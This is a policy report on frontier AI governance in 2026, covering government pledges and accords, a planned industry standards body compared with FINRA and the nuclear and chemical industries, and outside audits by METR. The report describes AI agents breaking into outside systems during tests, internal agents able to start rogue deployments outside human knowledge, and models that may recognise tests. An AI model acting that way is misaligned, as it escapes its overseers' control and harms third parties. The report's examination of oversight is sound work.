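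The administration does not plan to publish the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together its main points from people familiar with the discussions and from other news reports. A developer may give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it defines neither term clearly. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision may be classified.

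Under one reported provision, which goes further than most pledges, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs during the review, and the developer's own employees would have only limited use of it. This could reduce the danger from models that a company uses internally before anyone outside has examined them.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, and Gizmodo reported that their developers could release them without any government review. These models cannot be recalled once released, and the exemption would cover the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. Smaller companies fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them.

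Critics who disagree about regulation both objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is wary of regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Just Security was more positive about the June order. It argued that a government test for dangerous hacking ability would be a sound basis for mandatory review, but that the administration weakened this basis by refusing to make the review binding.

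Secrecy also makes a pledge much less effective. Officials can tell whether a company has submitted a model, but the public has no text to compare with the company's conduct, and consumers would struggle to claim that an unpublished promise misled them.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name follows a same-day order directing federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its commitments are also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, though reports from December list SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

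The accord is about a page long, calls for four layers of control and originally set no dates. The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and agreed deadlines with the companies on 3 December. The table combines Mascellino's account of the accord with the deadlines from a White House statement, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

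| Layer | What it should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
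| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord sets no penalty for a company that fails to do any of this. Trump called it "morally binding", praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and compared the document to a constitution. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the December deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

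A moral obligation of this kind works by embarrassing companies that break it, and the president is the person best placed to do that. But Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, so signatories have little reason to fear that a breach would lead to a law. The text does say that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

The signatories and the administration saw the accord differently. Amodei called it only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said much the same. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

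Outside the government, the most favourable reading came from the libertarian Cato Institute. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. At the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

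The December deadlines mostly support Wheeler's view. Each company writes its own roadmap and minimum standards. According to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting, the "key areas" that the controls must monitor are still not fully defined. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor has examined any of its models.

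Londono's approval is also partly justified. Signatories to the accord commit to having a team, an auditor and a committee, and outsiders can check whether these exist, which was rarely possible with the promises of 2023. Judging by past behavior, most signatories will probably have all three on time, because these measures have clear dates and cost little for companies of this size.

Giving the new teams power will be harder. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, reports also go to independent directors, which could help if the directors are willing to overrule the chief executive.

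### The Dumfries House Principles

In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles. King Charles III had invited developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted the principles.

The ten principles commit developers to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. They also cover prudence, fairness, human dignity and the environment. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. They may influence how executives talk about AI, and a king can draw more attention to them than a standards committee could. But it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to be prudent, and the 2023 commitments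 suggest that companies and the public will interpret such wording differently.

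## Industry standards bodies that police their members

Pledges are weak partly because each company interprets and checks its own promises. A self-regulatory organisation, which is a body that an industry runs or funds, takes over both jobs. It sets rules for its members and may discipline them. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one for frontier AI.

### How an industry polices itself

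Self-regulatory organisations differ in strictness, but a full one does five things:

- **Membership:** it decides who may join and what they must do to stay.
- **Rule-writing:** it turns general aims, such as treating customers fairly, into rules that an inspector can check.
- **Inspection:** its staff, or experts from other member companies, visit members and examine their records.
- **Discipline:** it can warn, fine, suspend or expel a member that breaks the rules.
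- **Funding:** it charges its members fees, so taxpayers do not pay for it.

If membership is voluntary, a company can always resign. This limits how severe the discipline can be, because no company will pay a fine larger than its membership is worth. Suppose membership is worth $100 million to a company because customers trust members more, and the body catches half of all breaches. The most that the company can expect to lose by breaking a rule is then:

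0.5 × $100 million = $50 million

A month's delay to a leading AI model could easily cost the company more than this. The limit is much higher if a company must be a member to do business, as American stockbrokers must.

### FINRA and the regulator above it

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms in the United States. It is a nonprofit funded by those firms, as Deutscher (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to it.

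FINRA writes detailed rules on matters such as how a broker must supervise its staff, and its examiners visit each firm at least once every four years. If they find a serious breach, FINRA can bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, mainly for misleading customers and for system failures, and ordered it to pay customers more than $12 million. FINRA's board must have more members from outside the industry than from inside it.

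The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It reviews FINRA's rules and can reject or rewrite them. It also hears appeals from firms FINRA has punished and can remove FINRA's officers.

The SEC has had to use its authority over the industry's own body. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many leading shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police its dealers, and the association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better oversight. The association had plenty of power over its members but did not use that power against them until outsiders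 exposed the problem.

Public supervision may also be legally required. The US Constitution limits how far the government can hand its powers to private bodies. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If American law required AI developers to obtain a private body's approval, that body would probably need a federal agency to supervise it too.

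### From a federal plan to a private one

On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis used *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* to propose an AI body modelled on FINRA. The timing was partly due to a US export-control order that had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight a month earlier. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

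Under the proposal, the body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class". Its developer would share the model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Hassabis wants the body to update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, and eventually to write secret ones, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass.

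Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would have to pass them before offering a frontier model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Industry would provide most of the money, but Axios reports that Hassabis wants independent experts to hold most of the board seats.

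The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that Trump administration officials had circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models. But David Sacks preferred a voluntary body like the film industry's ratings association, and mocked a system that would leave models "lined up in a queue" for approval. Constantin (2026) points out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that the administration had by then moved from debating whether to rely on self-regulation to debating how much to have.

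Accounts of Meta's part in this differ. Trump called Mark Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised the president against the idea. But *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026), citing Business Insider, reports that he did not ask Trump to drop the plan and instead argued that the body's appointees should share the president's light-touch approach. A body with such appointees could have all of FINRA's formal powers but seldom use them.

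The draft order then stalled. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) attributes this to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations may be true, since officials knew the two executives' views. Zuckerberg later helped shape the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026).

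李 reports that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. The three companies were already talking by then. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates their discussions to before 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later.

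### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The three companies provisionally named their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They do not appear to have announced a launch by early December, and they have not published a charter or member list.

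According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify independent auditors and spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. This last task could be useful because many of the pledges are vague.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models. The larger gap is in how SAFA would discipline its members, since Stan notes that the plan's enforcement powers "have not been set out".

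The table compares SAFA, as the press described it in September, with FINRA and with Hassabis's proposal.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes, by federal law | Not at first; later, to release frontier models in the US | Undecided |
| Who inspects or tests? | FINRA's examiners | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Outside testers, and possibly SAFA |
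| What is the penalty? | Fines, suspension or expulsion | None at first; later, exclusion from the US market | Not announced |
| Who supervises the body? | The SEC | The US government | No public body |
| Who pays? | Member firms | Mostly industry | Not announced |

SAFA is modeled on FINRA but so far lacks the compulsory membership, penalties and supervisor that make FINRA effective. The companies could add penalties by contract, with each member agreeing in advance to pay fines or to accept a ban on releasing a model that fails a test, but compulsory membership would need a law.

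Much would also depend on who ran the body. The leaders under discussion included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The three companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive (金融界, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026). Two of the candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Commerce Department's testing centre but also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. 李 adds that the group had not yet contacted everyone on the list.

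Some smaller developers distrust the effort to create an AI standards body. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to rivals writing them, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports.

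An industry standards body could favor large developers over small ones. Large developers can afford lengthy testing that would strain a small one, and they could write their existing practices into the standard. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which protects most start-ups. But a start-up would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor, and the incumbents would have helped to set the threshold. An independent majority on the board would reduce the problem, as would a public agency that could strike down unfair rules.

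### What the Frontier Model Forum already does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its three tasks are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance research, and to help companies and governments share information. The founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, also promised technical evaluations and a public library of solutions.

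The Forum has published guidance on subjects such as testing for biological risks, and it helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company that finds a new way to trick its model into giving dangerous answers can warn its rivals, whose models may have the same weakness.

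Such sharing works without penalties because every member gains from it. The Forum does not inspect or fine its members. Wang and colleagues found that Forum members kept far more of the White House commitments than other signatories did, though the companies that joined may already have been larger and more careful. 李 reports that one person who has worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations mainly to respond to public worry.

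### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear power industry is the most encouraging precedent. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced the same fault 18 months earlier and corrected it in time, but the operators at Three Mile Island never learned of it. Later in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and share such lessons, and every company that ran a commercial reactor joined.

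INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers from other utilities, who know what a well-run plant looks like and are hard to fool. The team watches operators at work for roughly two weeks, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where a poor grade is embarrassing.

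A bad grade also raises a utility's insurance premiums, because the insurer that the utilities own together takes the grades into account. That insurer requires the utilities to belong to INPO, so an expelled utility would have trouble insuring its plant. This gives INPO a serious penalty even though it cannot fine its members.

The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. Rees also found that peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's directors that management was to blame, and the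 two top executives left within months.

Safety improved a great deal in INPO's first decades. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which often signal that something has gone wrong, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the federal regulator also tightened its rules after 1979, and every utility joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members for comparison. Both INPO and the regulator missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through almost the full thickness of the reactor's steel lid.

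### The chemical industry after Bhopal

Some chemical companies did not join the industry's Responsible Care programme, so researchers could measure its effect more directly by comparing members with non-members. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the industry's main American trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. For more than a decade, the association did not require outside inspections or expel companies for ignoring the codes.

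Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. To avoid penalising companies for being large, they estimated the emissions expected from a plant of a given size and sector, then tracked whether each plant emitted more or less than that from 1987 to 1996.

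Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others. Companies that polluted more were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more need to improve their reputations.

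Responsible Care did help its members financially. Michael Barnett and Andrew King (2008) found that an accident at one chemical company tended to lower the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the industry created the programme. Investors apparently trusted members more, although the members' emissions did little to justify that trust. An AI standards body could likewise reassure the public and legislators before it had made anyone safer.

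Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for the fact that companies choose whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%.

These results may be consistent, because an explosion makes the news and harms the whole industry, so members share an interest in preventing it, while few people notice a gradual rise in emissions. If this is right, an AI body without strong penalties might do more to prevent visible incidents, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems, than to correct hidden weaknesses, such as poor protection of model weights.

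Both later studies used data from before the mid-2000s, when the association made outside certification a condition of membership. The effect of certification is less clear. Auditors check whether a company has a proper system for managing its risks, and a company can have such a system without reducing its emissions.

### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions for success

These precedents suggest that self-regulation works best when an industry has few firms, the firms share a reputation, the standards body can expel members in a way that seriously hurts them, and a regulator can step in if the body fails. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

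#### Few firms

A company has more reason to behave well if it bears a large share of the damage its own failures cause. If *n* equal companies share a reputation, each bears 1/*n* of the harm from a scandal, which is a third for each of SAFA's three founders but about 0.5% for each company in an association of 200 chemical companies. A small group can also agree on rules more quickly and notice more easily when members break them.

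Frontier AI meets this condition well if one counts only the leading American developers, but less well if one also counts Chinese laboratories and every company that could reach today's frontier in a year or two. As training methods improve, more companies will be able to build dangerous models, even if few can build the best ones.

#### A shared reputation

The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that AI developers share a reputation to some extent. Several companies' agents broke into outside systems, and the governments that responded called for control of frontier AI as a whole. A catastrophe at one developer would probably lead to strict laws for all developers.

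But AI developers compete far more directly than nuclear utilities did. In the 1980s most utilities had a local monopoly and could pass the cost of safety on to their customers. An engineer from one utility could inspect another's plant without learning anything that would help take its customers, whereas an OpenAI engineer who inspected Google's training methods could learn a great deal of competitive value. SAFA would therefore need inspectors who work for none of its members, and it would lose some of the expertise that makes INPO's visits effective.

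A developer can also gain from a rival's failure by advertising its own model as safer. This may encourage companies to invest in safety, but it gives them a reason to keep useful discoveries to themselves.

#### The power to exclude

INPO could threaten a utility's insurance, and FINRA can close a broker's business. SAFA could at most withdraw its approval, unless customers, insurers or governments required that approval. Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, could easily do without it. 李 reports that SAFA's first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, although SAFA could cover them later if their models reached the thresholds.

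The founders do control things that other developers need. Google, for example, sells computing power to rivals, including Anthropic, in which it owns a stake. If cloud providers refused to serve any developer that SAFA had expelled, few companies could ignore SAFA. But competitors that jointly cut off a rival would face problems under competition law.

Foreign developers are harder still to exclude. Hassabis would apply the tests to frontier models "no matter their country of origin", and a law could bar a Chinese company from the American market if its model failed, but the company could still sell that model everywhere else. Chinese developers have their own industry alliance with safety commitments. That alliance and the standards body could in principle recognise each other's tests, but neither could discipline the other's members.

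Open-weight models are the hardest for an industry body to police. The body can test a model before release if the developer agrees, but it cannot discipline the thousands of people who later download the model and remove its safeguards. INPO can return to a badly run plant and demand repairs, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the body would have to find the danger before release.

#### A regulator in reserve

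The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a reactor whose operator ignored INPO, and the SEC could force the stockbrokers' association to police its members. No American agency has comparable authority over frontier AI. The Commerce Department's centre tests models but does not license them.

The federal government can still intervene without such an agency. Axios reports that after the June export-control order, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same fate as Anthropic. But a government that acts case by case gives companies little idea of what they must do to avoid punishment, so it does not support any particular standard. The European Commission can fine developers under the AI Act, which gives it more predictable influence over companies that want European customers.

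Amodei has called for a federal agency modelled on the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. Hassabis would rather have a private body take the lead, with the government backing it. The precedents suggest that a private body could do much of the daily work under either plan, but would need the government's help with a member that refused to cooperate. The three companies had wanted federal oversight from the start, and they planned SAFA without it only after the draft order stalled.

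## Outside evaluation, audits and private certification

SAFA would rely on outside testers and auditors, as does the White House accord, which requires each signatory to hire an outside "auditor or evaluator". Auditing and evaluation are different work, so a company could hire someone to test a single model and leave its own practices unexamined.

### Testing, auditing and certifying

A tester finds out what a model does, for example by asking it to break into a practice network and recording how far it gets. An auditor compares a company's claims or practices with a stated standard, perhaps by checking which employees can copy a model's weights. A certifier decides whether a product or company meets a standard and, if it does, issues a certificate that customers, insurers or courts can rely on without repeating the work.

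Good test results are weak evidence of careful development. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made sound decisions throughout its design, not just because it passed its tests. In industries such as nuclear power, a safety case covers a system from design to retirement. Work on safety cases for frontier AI has mostly focused on the decision to release a model. A safety case written that late can become a formality for approving a decision already made, which engineers call "paper safety".

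An auditor also needs a standard to audit against, and frontier AI barely has one. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. For now, Cotra would have outside bodies work like scientists, gathering evidence about risk and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly one.

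### One evaluation from agreement to report

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot run by METR. It examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the process in unusual detail.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how quickly their models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided how much of its non-public information METR could disclose in the public report.

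METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response. This gave METR more independence than it had under some earlier agreements, which required it to submit its reports for approval.

The companies were still well protected. Any of them could withdraw from the pilot before approving the use of its information, and readers would never have learned that it had joined. They could also remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the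 evaluation.

METR nonetheless published its finding that internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust against efforts to stop them.

The companies did not pay for any of this. METR is funded mainly by donations. It does not take money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it accepts a significant amount of free model use. But it depends on the companies for access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which were done in partnership with developers. The other three covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Anyone can test open-weight models without permission, but an evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine a closed model before release.

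An unfavorable finding can lead a company to change what it publishes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated the review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both versions so readers could compare them. METR had no power to stop Anthropic from using the model in the meantime.

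### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. The 186-page report raises the company's own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also expects its monitoring and other controls to prevent most of the harm that lesser forms of misalignment could cause.

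METR's review of this argument appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

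Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. Limited capability becomes a weaker reason for confidence with each new, more capable generation of models.

This is also why METR could accept the report's conclusion without accepting the argument for it. Jurkovic and colleagues call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Failing to detect a problem is reassuring only if the methods are known to work. Anthropic partly concedes this by listing, among the report's limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

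Even this modest access let METR see examples in the internal report that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### What deeper access adds

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people received company hardware, office space and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

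METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November. In its public risk report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but less than twofold. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could as easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

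Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic's reason is fair, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could itself add to the danger. But the redactions mean outside scientists have to trust METR's judgement, which Cotra hoped to avoid.

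| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What a company could remove | What it did remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies (February to March) | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public information | Its own non-public information; it could also withdraw silently | Some supporting details |
| Review of the misalignment argument (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Any part, or the whole review | Nothing |
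| Assessment of research speed (November) | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The review that Anthropic could have suppressed was published in full, while the assessment based on the deepest access was published without most of its evidence. Evaluators who see more confidential information have more that they cannot publish, so better access does not necessarily leave the public better informed.

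Preparing for an outside review can also expose mistakes. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts to find the three intrusions it disclosed in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth intrusion. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. All four intrusions happened in tests that one outside partner had built and that a configuration error had left connected to the internet, so outside evaluators can also add to the risk.

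### How independent the evaluators are

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

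Gyges is right that METR lacks authority over Anthropic. Anthropic chose to give METR access, and no law would stop it from withdrawing that access. The criticism of METR's independence is less convincing, because METR said publicly that two of Anthropic's risk reports did not prove their conclusions, which an evaluator beholden to Anthropic would be unlikely to do.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the equity and financial conditions. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but since December 2025 it has had a business group that helps clients adopt Claude, so a damning report could hurt its sales. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, described external reviews across the industry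 as "far from independent".

### Grades of audit depth

Outsiders cannot tell from the words "independently audited" whether the auditors spent a week on interviews or a year inside the company. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to make the difference clear.

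Level 1 is a time-limited audit of specific systems and corresponds roughly to the best practice of the time. The auditor has limited access and must accept many of the company's claims without verifying them. At Level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the organisation as well as its models. Higher levels depend less and less on the company's good faith. At Level 4, the auditor continuously verifies the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive. Governments could rely on this degree of assurance in a treaty.

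The institute recommended Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's October review, based on one document, would rank at the bottom of this scale or below it. Employee-like access moves an audit towards Level 2, but nobody has yet shown how to do Level 4. The levels describe how thoroughly an auditor looked, so a company could undergo a very deep audit and still fail it.

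### When the audited company pays

In most industries, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, because a client that receives a bad report can hire a different auditor the next year.

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a failing report would lose the client, honesty costs $10 million. If outsiders would expose a false pass only one time in 20, the penalty for giving one must be larger than:

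$10 million ÷ 0.05 = $200 million

Few audit firms could pay this, and exposure may be even less likely when the danger is a rare catastrophe.

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain factories to have an annual environmental audit, and each factory hired its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%.

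The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. A randomly chosen group of 233 plants came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the repeat measurements earned more.

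Auditors working under these rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Pollution from the plants they audited fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show exactly how much each one contributed.

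The result is strong evidence that auditors respond to whoever controls their pay, but much of the setting does not carry over to AI. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and a second technician could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, whereas there is no agreed unit for measuring misalignment in AI. Gujarat also had many interchangeable auditors and a regulator that could penalise polluting plants. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and a developer might reasonably refuse to open its systems to one chosen at random.

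Paying evaluators from a common fund and having a second team repeat a sample of the tests would both be easier to copy. Neither would have changed much for METR, which the companies do not pay. The equivalent reform for METR would be to take decisions about access away from the companies, which probably requires a law.

### A market in certification

Some proposals would put competing private certifiers under a public licence. Most of them follow the same steps:

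1. A legislature decides what outcomes it wants, such as a limit on how far a model may help someone make a biological weapon.
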